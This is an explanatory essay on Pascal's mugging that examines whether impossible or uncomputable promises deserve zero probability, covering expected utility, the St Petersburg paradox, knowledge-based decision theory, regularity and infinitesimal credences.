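# Impossible and Uncomputable Promises: What Probability They Deserve and What Follows for Expected Utility

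## What a promise is worth when it may be impossible to keep

Pascal's mugging is a problem in decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain. A stranger asks for a small payment now and promises an enormous return later. The payer hardly believes the promise, but under the usual way of weighing risks, it seems the payer should hand over the money because the return is so large. One natural reply is that nobody could keep such a promise, and that an impossible promise deserves a probability of zero whatever it offers. This reply raises the questions of whether anyone is justified in assigning zero and what happens to the calculation if they are not, which concern the limits of knowledge as much as choice.

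The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, tells the story as a dialogue. A mugger stops Pascal in a dark alley and demands his wallet, but finds that he has forgotten his gun. He offers instead to bring Pascal double the value of the wallet's contents tomorrow if Pascal hands it over now. Pascal refuses, and refuses again at ten times the value. Pressed for a number, he puts the chance that the man would keep his promise at perhaps 1 in 1,000. The mugger then offers 2,000 times the value. The wallet holds 10 livres, so at those odds Pascal would get back 20 livres on average. Pascal replies that the man is much less likely to return with 20,000 livres than with 100, because he probably does not own that much.

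The mugger then offers happy life instead of money. He says he comes from the Seventh Dimension, where he has magical powers, and can give Pascal any finite amount of happy life. Pascal puts the chance that the man has such powers at 1 in a quadrillion, and the chance that he has them and would also use them to keep any promise he made at 1 in 10 quadrillion. Pascal values the 10 livres in his wallet at one happy day, and he counts two happy days as exactly twice as good as one. A promise of 10 quadrillion happy days would therefore be a fair exchange, since its expected value is one day. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion, which raises the expected value to 100 days. Pascal sees no flaw in the mathematics and hands over his wallet.

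The name comes from an earlier version by the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), in which a stranger threatens to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" (outside a computer simulation in which his victim unknowingly lives) to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people unless the victim gives him five dollars. That number takes only six characters to write, but it is far larger than a tower of exponents more than seven trillion threes high. Yudkowsky worries that a short description can raise the stakes much faster than it lowers the probability.

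### Credence and expected utility

A person's credence in a claim is how probable they think it is, as a number from 0 to 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* gives the example of someone who is 80 per cent confident in a claim and so has a credence of 0.8 in it.

Expected utility theory tells people to choose the act with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value times its probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice: Expected Utility* illustrates the rule with an umbrella. The chance of rain is 0.6. Walking with the umbrella is worth 5 whatever the weather, walking dry without it is worth 10, and getting wet is worth 0. Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it. Few people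 would dispute this, and the mugger's argument uses the same calculation with different numbers.

The mugger's argument requires Pascal's utility to be unbounded, as Pascal has told him it is. This means that for any good outcome, another is at least twice as good. The mugger can therefore make up for any fixed credence above zero by promising more. If the credence is 1 in *n*, a promise of more than *n* happy days has a higher expected value than a wallet worth one happy day. If instead no outcome could be worth more than a million happy days to Pascal, a chance of 1 in 10 quadrillion could add at most one ten-billionth of a day in expected value, and he would keep his wallet. The companion entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Normative Theories of Rational Choice: Rivals to Expected Utility* (2022), lists infinite or unbounded value among four major challenges to what it calls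 the prevailing theory.

The word "fixed" matters too. Pascal said of the 20,000 livres that credence should drop as the promise grows. Baumann (2009), in *Counting on numbers*, points out that the mugger never objects to this but avoids it by asking for a single credence that covers any promise he might make, and only then naming the promise.

### What has to hold before anyone delivers

The probability that the promisor delivers the happy days is the product of three credences: that the payoff is possible, that he can produce it given that it is possible, and that he will produce it given that he can.

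Bostrom's figures already contain the last of these. Pascal goes from 1 in a quadrillion for the powers to 1 in 10 quadrillion for the powers plus delivery, so he must think that a genuine wizard from the Seventh Dimension would keep his word one time in ten. The dialogue does not separate the other two, but some invented figures will do it. Say that Pascal gives 1 chance in 1,000 that anything whatever could provide one man with 1,000 quadrillion happy days, and 1 in a trillion that this man could do it if anything could. Then the chance of delivery is

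1/1,000 × 1/1,000,000,000,000 × 1/10 = 1/10,000,000,000,000,000

or 1 in 10 quadrillion, as before, and the promise is still worth 100 days.

If Pascal grows more sceptical about whether such a payoff is possible and lowers his credence from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a billion, the promise is worth only a ten-thousandth of a day to him. He then keeps his wallet, but only until the mugger promises a million times as much. If his credence is zero, the promise is worth nothing however much the mugger offers, and Pascal has nothing to weigh against the loss of one day. The gap between zero and one in a billion therefore matters far more to him than the gap between one in a billion and one in a thousand.

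Assigning zero probability to the man's ability or to his honesty would also end the calculation. But it is hard to see how Pascal could justify either, since strangers sometimes have unexpected resources and liars sometimes tell the truth. Of the grounds for assigning zero, only impossibility looks like something a person could prove.

A chance of bliss above zero is a reason to pay only if paying raises that chance. Expected utility uses the probability of each outcome supposing the person performs the act, so the person has to compare the chance of bliss after paying with the chance after refusing. Readers of Yudkowsky's post raised this point. One asked why withholding five dollars should make the deaths more likely rather than less, and another replied that people keep their word more often than they would by chance.

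*How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger* (Hiller and Hasan, 2023) builds a defence on the same point. It continues Bostrom's dialogue by adding a stranger, who asks the mugger to imagine that Pascal refuses and that one of the mugger's friends then offers Pascal 1,000 quadrillion days of bliss for refusing. If Pascal finds this just as likely as the mugger keeping his word, the two prospects cancel out and paying only loses him a day.

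The probabilities have to cancel almost exactly, though. With Bostrom's numbers, if the chance of a reward for refusing were 90 per cent of the chance of a reward for paying, the expected gain from paying would still be ten days. At 99 per cent it would fall to one day, which is what the wallet is worth, and every tenfold increase in the promised reward makes the allowable difference ten times smaller. Yudkowsky anticipated the problem that if the tiny probabilities do not quite cancel, the remainder will determine the choice. Hiller and Hasan reply that Pascal, given what he knows, has no reason to rate one collection of outlandish outcomes above the other. They add that a being with such powers would hardly need a wallet, so the request is evidence that the mugger lacks them. This justifies a lower credence, though not a credence of zero.

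### Five kinds of promise

How strong the case is for giving a promise zero probability depends on what the promisor offers. The 20,000 livres were beyond this man's means, but some people had sums that large. The payoff was therefore clearly possible, and Pascal's doubts were all about the man himself.

The mugger's promise of happy days conflicts with known physics. A thousand quadrillion days is about 2.7 quadrillion years, some 200,000 times the present age of the universe, and the mugger plans to provide them by magic. The promise is logically consistent, so if it is impossible, it is physically impossible, meaning that it violates the laws of nature. Giving it zero credence would require certainty about what those laws are and whether they hold everywhere, including in the Seventh Dimension.

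Other promises are uncomputable, meaning that no computer program could fulfil them, however much time and memory it had. The standard example is a device that can always correctly determine whether a given program will ever stop running. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this, so promising such a program is promising a contradiction, although a device of some other kind may only require very strange physics.

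Other promises contradict themselves, like the promise of a round square chocolate cake in Hiller and Hasan's dialogue. Anything else that mathematics excludes is also logically impossible, whether or not anyone has noticed. Euclid's short proof shows that there is no largest prime number, but a payer who has never seen it could easily think that a patient person might find one, and so give the promise some probability.

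The last kind of promise is infinite, such as the eternity in heaven in Pascal's Wager. *Evaluating the Infinite* (2025) explains that the expected value of such a promise stays infinite at any ordinary probability above zero. Bostrom's mugger, by contrast, says his powers are strictly finite, so Pascal cannot blame the paradoxes of infinity. The kinds can overlap, since an infinite promise may well violate physics too.

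Bostrom's mugger had asked how likely he was to deliver on *any* promise, however extravagant, and Hiller and Hasan's Pascal objects that this would include the cake. If the mugger claims that he would keep every promise he could utter, and some of those promises are contradictory, then the claim is certainly false. Pascal may give it a credence of zero, and multiplying zero by a larger reward still gives zero. The mugger then offers to promise only what is metaphysically possible, meaning possible in the widest sense, under any laws of nature. If a promise fails that test, the deal is off.

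The mugger gives up very little by this concession, since his magic passes the test as long as it is consistent. In return, he can ask Pascal to accept what philosophers call regularity, the rule that every metaphysical possibility should have a probability above zero. Once Pascal accepts it, he can no longer say the mugger has no chance of delivering. But the mugger's guarantee gives neither of them a way to tell which promises are possible. If the promised bliss concealed a contradiction, as the idea of a largest prime does, the deal would be off, perhaps without either man knowing.

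### Where the main answers part

The main answers differ over where Pascal should have stopped the calculation. One option is to give the promise zero probability. *What is so wrong with the dogmatic solution to recklessness*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, favours this "dogmatic" course for claims to influence infinite amounts of value. Defenders of regularity reject assigning zero probability to anything possible, however absurd it sounds. Baumann would lower the credence as the promised reward grows. Hiller and Hasan keep the mugger's offer in the calculation but offset it with equally wild rewards for refusing.

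Some decision theorists cap utility so that no promise can be large enough to outweigh its improbability. Kosonen (2025), in *Expected Value Fanaticism*, describes two other proposals: treating very small probabilities as zero, and excluding outcomes one knows will not happen before calculating expected utility. Wilkinson (2022), in *In defence of fanaticism*, accepts fanaticism, the uncomfortable principle behind the mugger's calculation. Under this principle, any sure finite good is worse than some tiny chance of a large enough finite good. Wilkinson argues that rejecting it has worse consequences. Tarsney (2026), in *Small Probabilities and High Stakes*, holds that rationality permits a range of attitudes to such long shots and rules out only the most sweeping versions of fanaticism and its opposite.

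## The case for giving an impossible promise probability zero

Anyone who follows the ordinary rules of probability already gives some promises a credence of zero. Under those rules, every logical truth has a probability of 1, and if two claims cannot both be true, the probability that one or the other is true is the sum of their probabilities. A claim and its denial cannot both be true, and one of them must be, so their probabilities add up to 1. The denial of a contradiction is a logical truth, so it has a probability of 1 and the contradiction has a probability of 0. Pascal could therefore dismiss the promise of a round square cake because it is contradictory.

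The argument covers fewer promises than it may seem to. Suppose the mugger promises to name an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture says that no such number exists. If the conjecture is true, the promise is contradictory and has probability zero, but a payer without a proof cannot tell whether it is true. Hájek and Jackson, in *Pascalian Expectations and Explorations*, allow that a trivial falsehood such as 0 = 1 may deserve a credence of zero. They deny that Goldbach's conjecture does, even though it is either necessarily true or necessarily false. The rules of probability describe a reasoner who has already worked out all of logic and mathematics. Everyone else has to rely on proofs, which can contain mistakes.

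Bostrom's mugger promises happy days, which involve no obvious contradiction. If his promise deserves probability zero, the reason must come from what Pascal knows about the world or from what he needs to make decisions at all.

### The St Petersburg game

Mathematicians met a similar offer three centuries ago. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* traces it to a letter that Nicolaus Bernoulli wrote in 1713 about a game with a die, which the mathematician Cramér simplified to a coin in 1728. In the modern version, someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. If the first head comes on toss *n*, the player wins 2^*n* units of utility. The prize is therefore 2 units for a head on the first toss, 4 for a first head on the second, 8 on the third, and so on. The expected utility is

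1/2 × 2 + 1/4 × 4 + 1/8 × 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + … = ∞

Every prize is finite, as with the mugger's offer, but each toss on which the game might end adds one unit to the game's expected utility. There is no last toss, so the expected utility is infinite. Under expected utility theory, the player should therefore give up any finite amount for a single game, although half of all games yield only 2 units and three quarters yield no more than 4.

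The philosopher Richard Jeffrey wrote in 1983 that whoever offers the St. Petersburg game "is a liar, for he is pretending to have an indefinitely ...". Buffon and Fontaine had raised similar objections in the eighteenth century.

A limit on what the bank can pay makes the game's expected utility finite. Suppose the bank can pay at most 2^40 units, or about 1.1 trillion. A first head on any of the first 40 tosses still adds one unit to the expected utility, which makes 40. If all 40 tosses land tails, the bank pays its maximum of 2^40 units. The chance of this is 1 in 2^40, so it adds one more unit and brings the total to 41.

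In general, a bank of 2^*k* units makes the game worth *k* + 1, so doubling the bank adds only one unit to the game's value. If the bank holds 2^20 dollars (about a million), the game is worth $21. Hájek and Jackson think that most people would not pay more than $20 to play, a cautious limit that is close to the right price for a bank of that size.

However, Jeffrey's answer works only if the player is certain that the bank is limited. Suppose the player assigns a probability of one in a million to the bank being unlimited and otherwise believes in the limit of 2^40. Each possible toss after the fortieth then adds a millionth of a unit, so every further million tosses add a whole unit, and the sum again grows without limit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Hájek and Smithson with the general point that the paradox is contagious. Any credence above zero in an unlimited bank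 makes the expected utility infinite.

Even if the player is certain that the bank is finite, the game's expected value may still be infinite if the player has no idea how large the bank is. Suppose that for every *n*, the player's credence that the bank could pay at least 2^*n* units is 1/*n*. The game is then worth 1 + (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …), a sum that grows slowly but without limit. To keep the value finite, the player needs either a definite limit on the bank's size or a credence that falls faster than 1/*n*.

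The mugger is harder to dismiss than the St Petersburg bank, which pays in money. When someone suggested that the treasury could print the bank's winnings, Jeffrey replied that this would eventually cause inflation. The mugger offers happy days, which cause no inflation and need no storage. Hiller and Hasan discuss Jeffrey's reply and conclude that the mugger's offer is the deeper paradox, because the mugger need not show that he has anything. He only needs Pascal to think there is some chance that he will deliver.

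### What Pascal knows about the mugger

Jeffrey did not say that the man offering the game was probably a liar. He wrote as someone who knew it, and some philosophers think that knowledge of this kind is exactly what justifies a zero. Williamson (2009), in *Probability and Danger*, holds that the probability that matters most in science is probability on the evidence, and that a person's evidence is simply what that person knows. Fassio and Gao, in *Do We Really Need a Knowledge-Based Decision Theory?*, explain how several philosophers have carried this idea over to decisions. The probability of a claim *p* for someone whose total knowledge is *K* is

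P(*p* | *K*) = P(*p* and *K*) / P(*K*)

Let *p* be the claim that the mugger will deliver 1,000 quadrillion happy days. If Pascal knows that the mugger will not, then *K* includes the denial of *p*. "*p* and *K*" is then a contradiction, so its probability is zero, and so is the fraction. The argument requires only two premises: that Pascal knows the mugger cannot do this, and that decisions should rest on what people know.

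Frank Hong's *Know Your Way Out of St. Petersburg* (2024) starts from much the same ideas, that knowledge should guide action and that people know many non-trivial things. It develops them into a "knowledge-first" decision theory that avoids fanaticism about the St Petersburg game and offers a reason for discounting small probabilities. Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, describes a version in which the decision-maker leaves out of the calculation any possibility that they know is false, even if they have some credence in it. If Pascal knows that the mugger will not keep his promise, he can therefore keep his wallet even though his credence in the promise stays above zero.

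Much depends on whether Pascal knows the promise is false or only thinks it very improbable. A tiny probability that it is true does not by itself give him knowledge that it is false. Most people would hesitate to say they know their lottery ticket will lose, however long the odds, and Fassio and Gao mention that it seems irrational to sell a ticket on the grounds that it will lose. But Pascal has more than long odds to go on. Some ticket usually wins the lottery, whereas he has no reason to think that anybody ever gets quadrillions of happy days from a mugger. Baker adds that outlandish hypotheses usually explain the facts less well than ordinary ones, such as that the mugger is lying.

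A case that Hájek and Jackson take from Kaczmarek makes it harder to say which promises deserve probability zero. A warlord has a medicine that could save millions of lives, and she will release it if someone gives her a wallet and it snows in Los Angeles next week. Hájek and Jackson call the chance of snow astronomically small, yet handing over the wallet seems reasonable, or at least more reasonable than paying the mugger. People often say they know it will not snow there next week. If they are right, the knowledge argument gives the medicine's release a probability of zero, which implies that they should keep the wallet. Defenders of the argument can reply that weather is more like a lottery, with some real chance of snow, but they then have to explain why a person can know that there are no wizards but not that it won't snow next week.

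Also, a person can only know what is true. If the mugger is a wizard, Pascal does not know that he is a fraud, however sensible it is to think so. One Pascal might meet a fraud while another meets a wizard who looks and talks just like the fraud. The promise may have probability zero for the first Pascal, but it has a probability above zero for the second, and neither can tell which he is by examining his reasons. The theory may still be right about what each should do, but it gives Pascal less help than he might hope for, because he has to know whether the man is a fraud before he can apply it.

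Whether Pascal knows that the man cannot keep his promise also depends on its size. Pascal does not know that the man lacks 20,000 livres, but he does know that the man cannot deliver 1,000 quadrillion happy days. The boundary between what he knows and does not know lies somewhere between the two, and it will be blurred. Baker illustrates the general point with someone who judges at a glance that a hall holds at least fifty people. If it holds exactly fifty, the judgement is true but too close to error to count as knowledge. A clever mugger would therefore promise as much as he could without Pascal knowing that he cannot deliver it.

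This is less of a threat than it sounds if the edge is low enough. Suppose it lies at 10,000 extra happy days, about 27 years, which some unusual medicine might provide, and Pascal gives the man one chance in a million of delivering them. The offer is then worth a hundredth of a happy day, while the wallet is worth a whole one. So if Pascal knows that the man can't deliver anything much larger, he can refuse every offer without knowing exactly where his knowledge stops.

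### Whether the knowledge survives high stakes

People often stop relying on what they know when the stakes are high. In *Knowledge*, Weatherson (2024) imagines Anisa, who has learned the date of the Battle of Agincourt from a reliable history book. She then plays a game in which she chooses one of two sentences and wins a prize if she correctly judges whether it is true. The sentences are "Two plus two equals four" and "The Battle of Agincourt was in 1415." She should clearly choose the first. But if she still knew the date, both sentences would have a probability of 1 and she would have no reason to prefer either. Weatherson concludes that she no longer knows the date during the game.

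If knowledge depends on the choice in this way, the mugger can take away Pascal's knowledge that he is a fraud by promising more. When the mugger offers twice the contents of the wallet, Pascal can rely on his belief that the man is a fraud, because the small chance of being wrong would not affect his decision. Once the promise is large enough for that chance to favour paying, Pascal can no longer take the fraud for granted. He then loses both the knowledge and the probability of zero that rested on it, just when he needs them to justify refusing.

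If the knowledge instead survives whatever the stakes, a different problem arises. Suppose a bystander offers Pascal one coin if the mugger fails to deliver, but Pascal forfeits his life if the mugger succeeds. If failure has probability 1, the bet is worth exactly one coin and Pascal should take it. The same reasoning applies to anything else Pascal knows, such as what he had for breakfast, yet few people would bet their lives on that to win a coin. *Decisions and Higher-Order Knowledge* (2017) calls this the prodigality problem, following Greco. It proposes to stop assigning probability 1 when the risks are high, by tying more important goods to higher-order knowledge, such as knowing that one knows.

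That repair works for the breakfast bet, but the mugger may be able to exploit it. Expected utility theory treats missing out on a quadrillion days as just as serious as losing them. If a greater promise therefore demands a higher order of knowledge, the mugger can keep raising the promise until Pascal lacks the knowledge required. A defender could apply the stricter standard only to losses, but the mugger could then switch to threats, as the stranger in Yudkowsky's version does.

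Fassio and Gao doubt that the theory has enough support apart from such puzzles. In one of their cases, Grace searches the dining room for her keys and looks straight at them on an otherwise empty table, but doesn't realize they are there. She knows only that the keys are somewhere in the room, so on a theory based on her knowledge, she should keep searching. That seems irrational to Fassio and Gao, though they grant that some philosophers disagree. They conclude that the theory's defenders need a better reason for adopting it, but do not claim to have refuted it. Until its defenders supply one, the theory's case for giving the mugger's promise probability zero is weaker than it first appeared.

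### Choosing the zero for its results

The "dogmatic" solution keeps the aim of maximising expected utility and changes only the beliefs that go into the calculation. It does not require Pascal to know that the mugger is lying. Its defence on the Effective Altruism Forum starts from that aim and the claim that utility has no upper limit, at least in ethics, since helping twice as many people to the same degree does twice as much good. The argument is that practical decisions become impossible if some available acts have infinite expected utility, so people should start with probabilities that make large effects unlikely, and give zero to the claim that they can influence an infinite amount of value.

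On this defence, credence in a finite promise, such as the 1,000 quadrillion days, should shrink as the promise grows, and only infinite promises get exactly zero. A blunter dogmatist could give zero to both. An example from Hájek and Jackson shows the appeal of doing so. If every stranger has some chance of being a secret benefactor who rewards gifts of wallets, Pascal need not wait for a mugger. He could give his wallet to anyone in a crowd, and then do the same with the next person.

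The solution still allows some long shots. In a close election with *N* voters, one vote may have roughly a 1/*N* chance of deciding the result, and the result may matter in proportion to *N*, so voting can be worthwhile. The voter has a positive reason to think the chance is about that size. The mugger offers no such reason and relies on Pascal being unable to rule out that he will keep his promise.

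An obvious objection is that the dogmatist picks a belief to avoid an action, instead of forming beliefs from the evidence and then acting on them, as people normally do. Hiller and Hasan's mugger makes a similar objection when Pascal changes his probability function to keep his wallet, and Pascal admits that he has no independent idea of what the function should look like.

The reply in the forum defence is a comparison to Occam's razor, the preference for simpler explanations. Suppose a coin lands heads 99 times in a row. If every sequence of 100 tosses was equally likely at the start, the next toss is still as likely to be tails as heads, and the observer has learned nothing from the first 99. To learn from experience, people must begin by favouring simple patterns, and they cannot justify this by experience without arguing in a circle. They accept this preference because they could not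 manage without it, and the dogmatist asks them to accept probability zero for impossible promises on the same grounds.

The comparison is fair up to a point. Some starting assumption is unavoidable, and usefulness may be the best reason for choosing one. But nobody could learn anything without preferring some patterns to others, whereas people who refuse to be dogmatic about large promises have other ways to avoid paying the mugger. They could cap their utilities or ignore very small probabilities without changing their beliefs about the mugger. These remedies have problems too, but as long as they are available, the dogmatist can't claim that dogmatism is necessary.

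Making the promise smaller can show whether Pascal gives it probability zero just to avoid the conclusion. Suppose the mugger offers to use his magic to produce a single biscuit. If Pascal's reason for giving zero is that he knows there is no such magic, he should give the biscuit zero as well. If he gives zero to the quadrillions but one in a billion to the biscuit, his zero depends on the size of the reward. A greater feat takes more power, so it could be reasonable to give it a lower credence, but that alone does not justify zero.

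The forum defender also replies that a probability only describes how someone will choose between bets. Pascal can then give the mugger's promise probability zero as a policy of never acting on the offer, without claiming to be certain that the mugger is lying. This removes the charge of overconfidence, but it also makes the solution look much more like a new decision rule, since the number no longer represents how likely Pascal thinks the promise is. And if Pascal applies the ordinary rules of probability to later evidence, he has to keep to the policy whatever the mugger shows him, because no evidence can raise a probability of exactly zero.

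## The case for never giving a possible promise probability zero

Regularity is the rule that only impossible claims may get a credence of zero. If the mugger's magic is possible, the rule forbids giving his promise zero credence. Philosophers defend the rule mainly by arguing that no evidence can change a credence of zero, and that having one permits a person to take bets they can lose but cannot win.

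The philosopher Rudolf Carnap called a probability function "regular" if it gives zero only to contradictions. In the mid-1950s, Abner Shimony and John Kemeny studied a matching condition on bets. According to *On Falling Short of Strict Coherence* (1968), Shimony called it coherence and Kemeny strict fairness, though by then many people called it strict coherence. In 1980, David Lewis required any reasonable person's starting credences to be regular. The statistician Dennis Lindley named the idea Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell, who in 1650 begged the Church of Scotland to think it possible that it was mistaken. Lindley advised giving a small probability to the moon being made of green cheese, because if you give it zero, even astronauts returning with samples of the cheese could not change your mind.

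The rule's requirements depend on what "possible" means. Hájek, in *Staying Regular?*, gives counterexamples to two readings. If it means "not ruled out by logic alone", everyone must give some credence to the claim that Clinton is the number 17. If it means "metaphysically possible", as it did for Hiller and Hasan's mugger, everyone must give some credence to there being no thinking things, although anyone who believed this would be wrong. Hájek finds a third reading most promising, on which "possible" covers what the person treats as a live possibility, such as anything they are not certain is false. On that reading, someone who is already certain that the mugger will fail may give his promise probability zero. Bostrom's Pascal is not certain of this, and a person can believe something firmly without being certain of it.

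### A zero that no evidence can move

Suppose the mugger starts to deliver. The morning after the robbery, Pascal wakes up a year younger, and the same thing happens every morning after that. If he began with zero credence that the mugger would keep his promise, Bayes' rule gives

P(keeps promise | younger) = P(younger | keeps promise) × 0 / P(younger) = 0

The second morning's calculation starts from zero again, and so does the thousandth.

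A Pascal who began at 1 in 10 quadrillion would fare much better. Say that each such morning is 1,000 times as likely if the mugger is keeping his promise as it is otherwise, since Pascal might be ill or dreaming. Each morning then multiplies the odds by 1,000. After five mornings they are 10 to 1 against the mugger, and after six they are 100 to 1 in his favour. (This treats each morning as fresh evidence. One long dream would explain all six, so a real Pascal should move more slowly.)

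Easwaran (2014), in *Regularity and Hyperreal Credences*, traces this argument to Lewis, who wrote that people who give possibilities probability zero "would stubbornly refuse to believe" some claims whatever the evidence. Lewis also worried that such people could be left with no new credence at all. If Pascal had given probability zero to waking up younger and then woke up younger, the formula for updating his credences would divide by zero.

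Easwaran replies that both arguments rely on defining conditional probability as a ratio. Karl Popper instead treated conditional probabilities as basic, which lets a person have a definite credence in a claim given evidence that had probability zero. A claim's probability can then rise from zero, provided that the evidence for it also started at zero. Rescorla (2024), in *Bayesian defeat of certainties*, warns that people who update only by the ratio formula risk staying permanently certain of claims despite overwhelming evidence against them.

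Popper's approach does not do much for a dogmatic Pascal, because waking up younger should not have probability zero for him. He could easily dream it. Popper also keeps the multiplication rule, which gives

P(keeps promise) ≥ P(keeps promise and younger) = P(keeps promise | younger) × P(younger)

If both factors on the right are above zero, the left side must be too. So if Pascal accepts that six such mornings might happen and that they would give him some credence in the promise, he cannot now give the promise probability zero. To keep the zero, he has to insist that no such evidence would ever sway him.

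Learning also creates a difficulty for regularity. When people update by the usual rule, their credence in what they learn goes to 1 and their credence in its denial goes to 0, even if the denial is metaphysically possible. Lewis avoided this by applying regularity only to the credences people have before any evidence comes in. But then someone who thinks Pascal knows the mugger is a fraud can accept Lewis's rule and still say that what Pascal has learned reduces his credence in the promise to 0. Richard Jeffrey's alternative method of updating avoids these zeros by letting people learn from evidence without becoming certain of it.

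### A bet that can lose and cannot win

The second argument builds on Bruno de Finetti's idea that a person's credences are the prices at which they would buy or sell bets. De Finetti called a set of prices coherent if no combination of bets at those prices guarantees a loss, and he proved that prices are coherent exactly when they follow the rules of probability. Shimony and Kemeny were bothered that a coherent bookmaker may offer a bet that he can lose but never win, as Flaminio (2021) describes in *Three characterizations of strict coherence on infinite-valued events*.

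Suppose a bystander asks Pascal for a ticket that pays one livre if the mugger delivers. If Pascal's credence in delivery is zero, the ticket's fair price is zero, so he may give it away. He then loses a livre if the mugger delivers and gains nothing otherwise. *The Dutch Book Argument for Regularity* (2018) sets out the same bet in pounds. The bet passes de Finetti's test, which rules out only guaranteed losses, but it violates strict coherence, which requires every possible loss to come with a possible gain. If Pascal's credence were one in a million, he would charge at least a millionth of a livre, and so would have something to gain. For ordinary yes-or-no events, strictly coherent prices are exactly those that fit a regular probability function.

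Easwaran agrees that Pascal should keep the ticket, but denies that a credence of zero commits him to giving it away. The two options have the same expected value, and Pascal can break the tie by noticing that he might lose a livre only if he gives the ticket away.

If tie-breaking is allowed, this argument gives Pascal little reason to pay the mugger. He should accept the promise if it is free, since he might gain something and would lose nothing. But the mugger wants his wallet in return, and if Pascal gives the promise zero credence, keeping the wallet has higher expected utility, so tie-breaking doesn't apply.

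### Whether zero is a probability at all

Yudkowsky goes further than regularity in *0 And 1 Are Not Probabilities*, a post on Read the Sequences. A probability *P* corresponds to odds of *P*/(1 − *P*), and people can add up evidence by using the logarithm of the odds. Yudkowsky measures this in decibels, so multiplying the odds by ten adds 10 decibels. A claim with a probability of 0.0001 is at about −40 decibels. Evidence that is 100 times as likely if the claim is true adds 20, which raises the claim to −20, or a probability of about 0.01. Pascal's 1 in 10 quadrillion is −160 decibels, and each younger morning adds 30.

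A probability of zero would lie infinitely far down this scale, so reaching it would take infinitely strong evidence. Yudkowsky concludes that 0 and 1 are not probabilities, just as infinity is not an integer. Even a die is not certain to show a number from 1 to 6, since it might land on its edge.

One reply is that the rules of probability need both numbers, 1 for logical truths and 0 for their denials. Yudkowsky admits that without them, mathematicians would have to rederive the theorems that rely on probabilities summing to 1. His argument also depends heavily on the choice of scale. A logarithmic scale of wealth leaves out zero, even though a person can have no money. Defenders of regularity do not have to reject 0 and 1 as probabilities, since their rule allows contradictions to have probability zero.

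### Possible events with probability zero

A radium atom is a harder case for regularity. The atom might decay at exactly noon, and Hájek and Jackson point out that standard probability theory gives this event a probability of zero. The chance that the atom decays within a given interval around noon shrinks towards zero as the interval narrows. Noon lies inside every such interval, so the probability of decay at exactly noon must be smaller than any positive real number. Yet if the atom decays, it must do so at some instant, and noon is as possible as any other.

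Giving some instants more probability than others does not solve the problem. At most two exclusive outcomes can each have a probability of 1/2 or more, at most three can have 1/3 or more, and so on. Every positive real number is at least as large as one of these fractions, so someone could list every outcome with a positive probability by working through the fractions in order. But the instants in a minute are uncountable, which means that no list, even an infinite one, can include them all. Some instants must therefore get probability zero. O'Neill (2014) explains in *An Exposition of Possibility and Probability* that the problem need not arise when a list can include all the outcomes, because they can have probabilities such as 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on.

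Anyone who doubts that decay times are infinitely precise can consider Easwaran's example of a physical constant. Measurements narrow its value to a range, but any exact value within that range has a probability below every positive real number. The same is true of a fair coin landing heads forever, because the chance of *n* heads in a row is 1/2^*n*, and the chance of an endless run is smaller than 1/2^*n* for every *n*.

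Possible events with probability zero also cause trouble for expected utility. Hájek imagines throwing a dart at random at the line from 0 to 1. One option pays a million dollars if the dart lands exactly on 1/2 and nothing otherwise, while the other always pays nothing. Both have an expected utility of zero, but the first might make the player rich and cannot leave them worse off. Hájek prefers the first option and considers this a counterexample to expected utility theory as people usually interpret it. But O'Neill regards each such event as irrelevant to decisions, because leaving it out does not change the probability of anything else.

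### Infinitesimals and their critics

Brian Skyrms and Lewis proposed in 1980 to preserve regularity with infinitesimals, which are numbers above zero but smaller than every positive real number. Abraham Robinson had shown in the 1960s how to add such numbers to the real numbers to form the hyperreals, which keep the ordinary rules of arithmetic. If ε is an infinitesimal, so are 2ε and ε/5, while 1/ε is infinitely large. The mathematicians Bernstein and Wattenberg used the hyperreals to give every point where a dart might land a probability above zero.

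Williamson argued in 2007 that infinitesimals cannot rescue the endless run of heads. Easwaran presents the argument with two fair coins. Someone tosses the first coin once a second for ever, and someone else does the same with the second coin, starting one second later. Let *p* be the probability that the first coin always lands heads. The starting time should not matter, so the second coin also has probability *p* of always landing heads. But the second coin's tosses happen at the same moments as all the first coin's tosses after its opening one. The probability that the first coin lands heads on all of those later tosses should therefore be *p* too. To land heads every time, the first coin needs heads on the opening toss and on all the later ones, so

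*p* = 1/2 × *p*

No number equals half of itself except zero, and this is as true of infinitesimals as of real numbers.

Bottazzi and Katz (2025), in *History of Archimedean and Non-Archimedean Approaches to Uniform Processes*, reply that the argument depends on numbering the tosses 1, 2, 3, without end. They regard this as a choice of mathematical model, not a fact about coins. In another model, the sequence has an infinitely large hyperreal number of tosses. Leaving out one toss then makes the sequence shorter, so its probability may change.

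Easwaran himself doubts that a person could have a particular infinitesimal credence. He assumes that credences depend on the physical facts and that real numbers can describe all those facts. Getting from such a description to a particular infinitesimal would take a function whose existence mathematicians can prove only with the Axiom of Choice, which guarantees that certain sets exist without showing how to construct them. Easwaran finds it implausible that a person's credences depend on the physical world in such a complicated way. If he is right, nothing about Pascal could make his credence in an ordinary claim one infinitesimal rather than another.

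Hájek describes the dispute over regularity as an arms race. If its defenders add infinitesimals to the scale of probabilities, its opponents can add infinitesimally spaced points to the line at which they throw the dart. Each point then lies inside intervals of every infinitesimal width, so its probability is smaller than every infinitesimal and must be zero. *Cardinality and Bayesian regularity* (Pruss 2012) proves more generally that, even with infinitesimals, some option gets zero if there are enough exclusive options. *Cardinality Arguments Against Regular Probability Measures* (Hofweber 2018) replies that for any set of possibilities, however large, some system of hyperreals can give them all positive probabilities. The two results are compatible because Pruss fixes the numbers before the possibilities, and Hofweber does the reverse. Hájek objects that the usual theory has to settle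 which numbers can be probabilities before anyone applies it.

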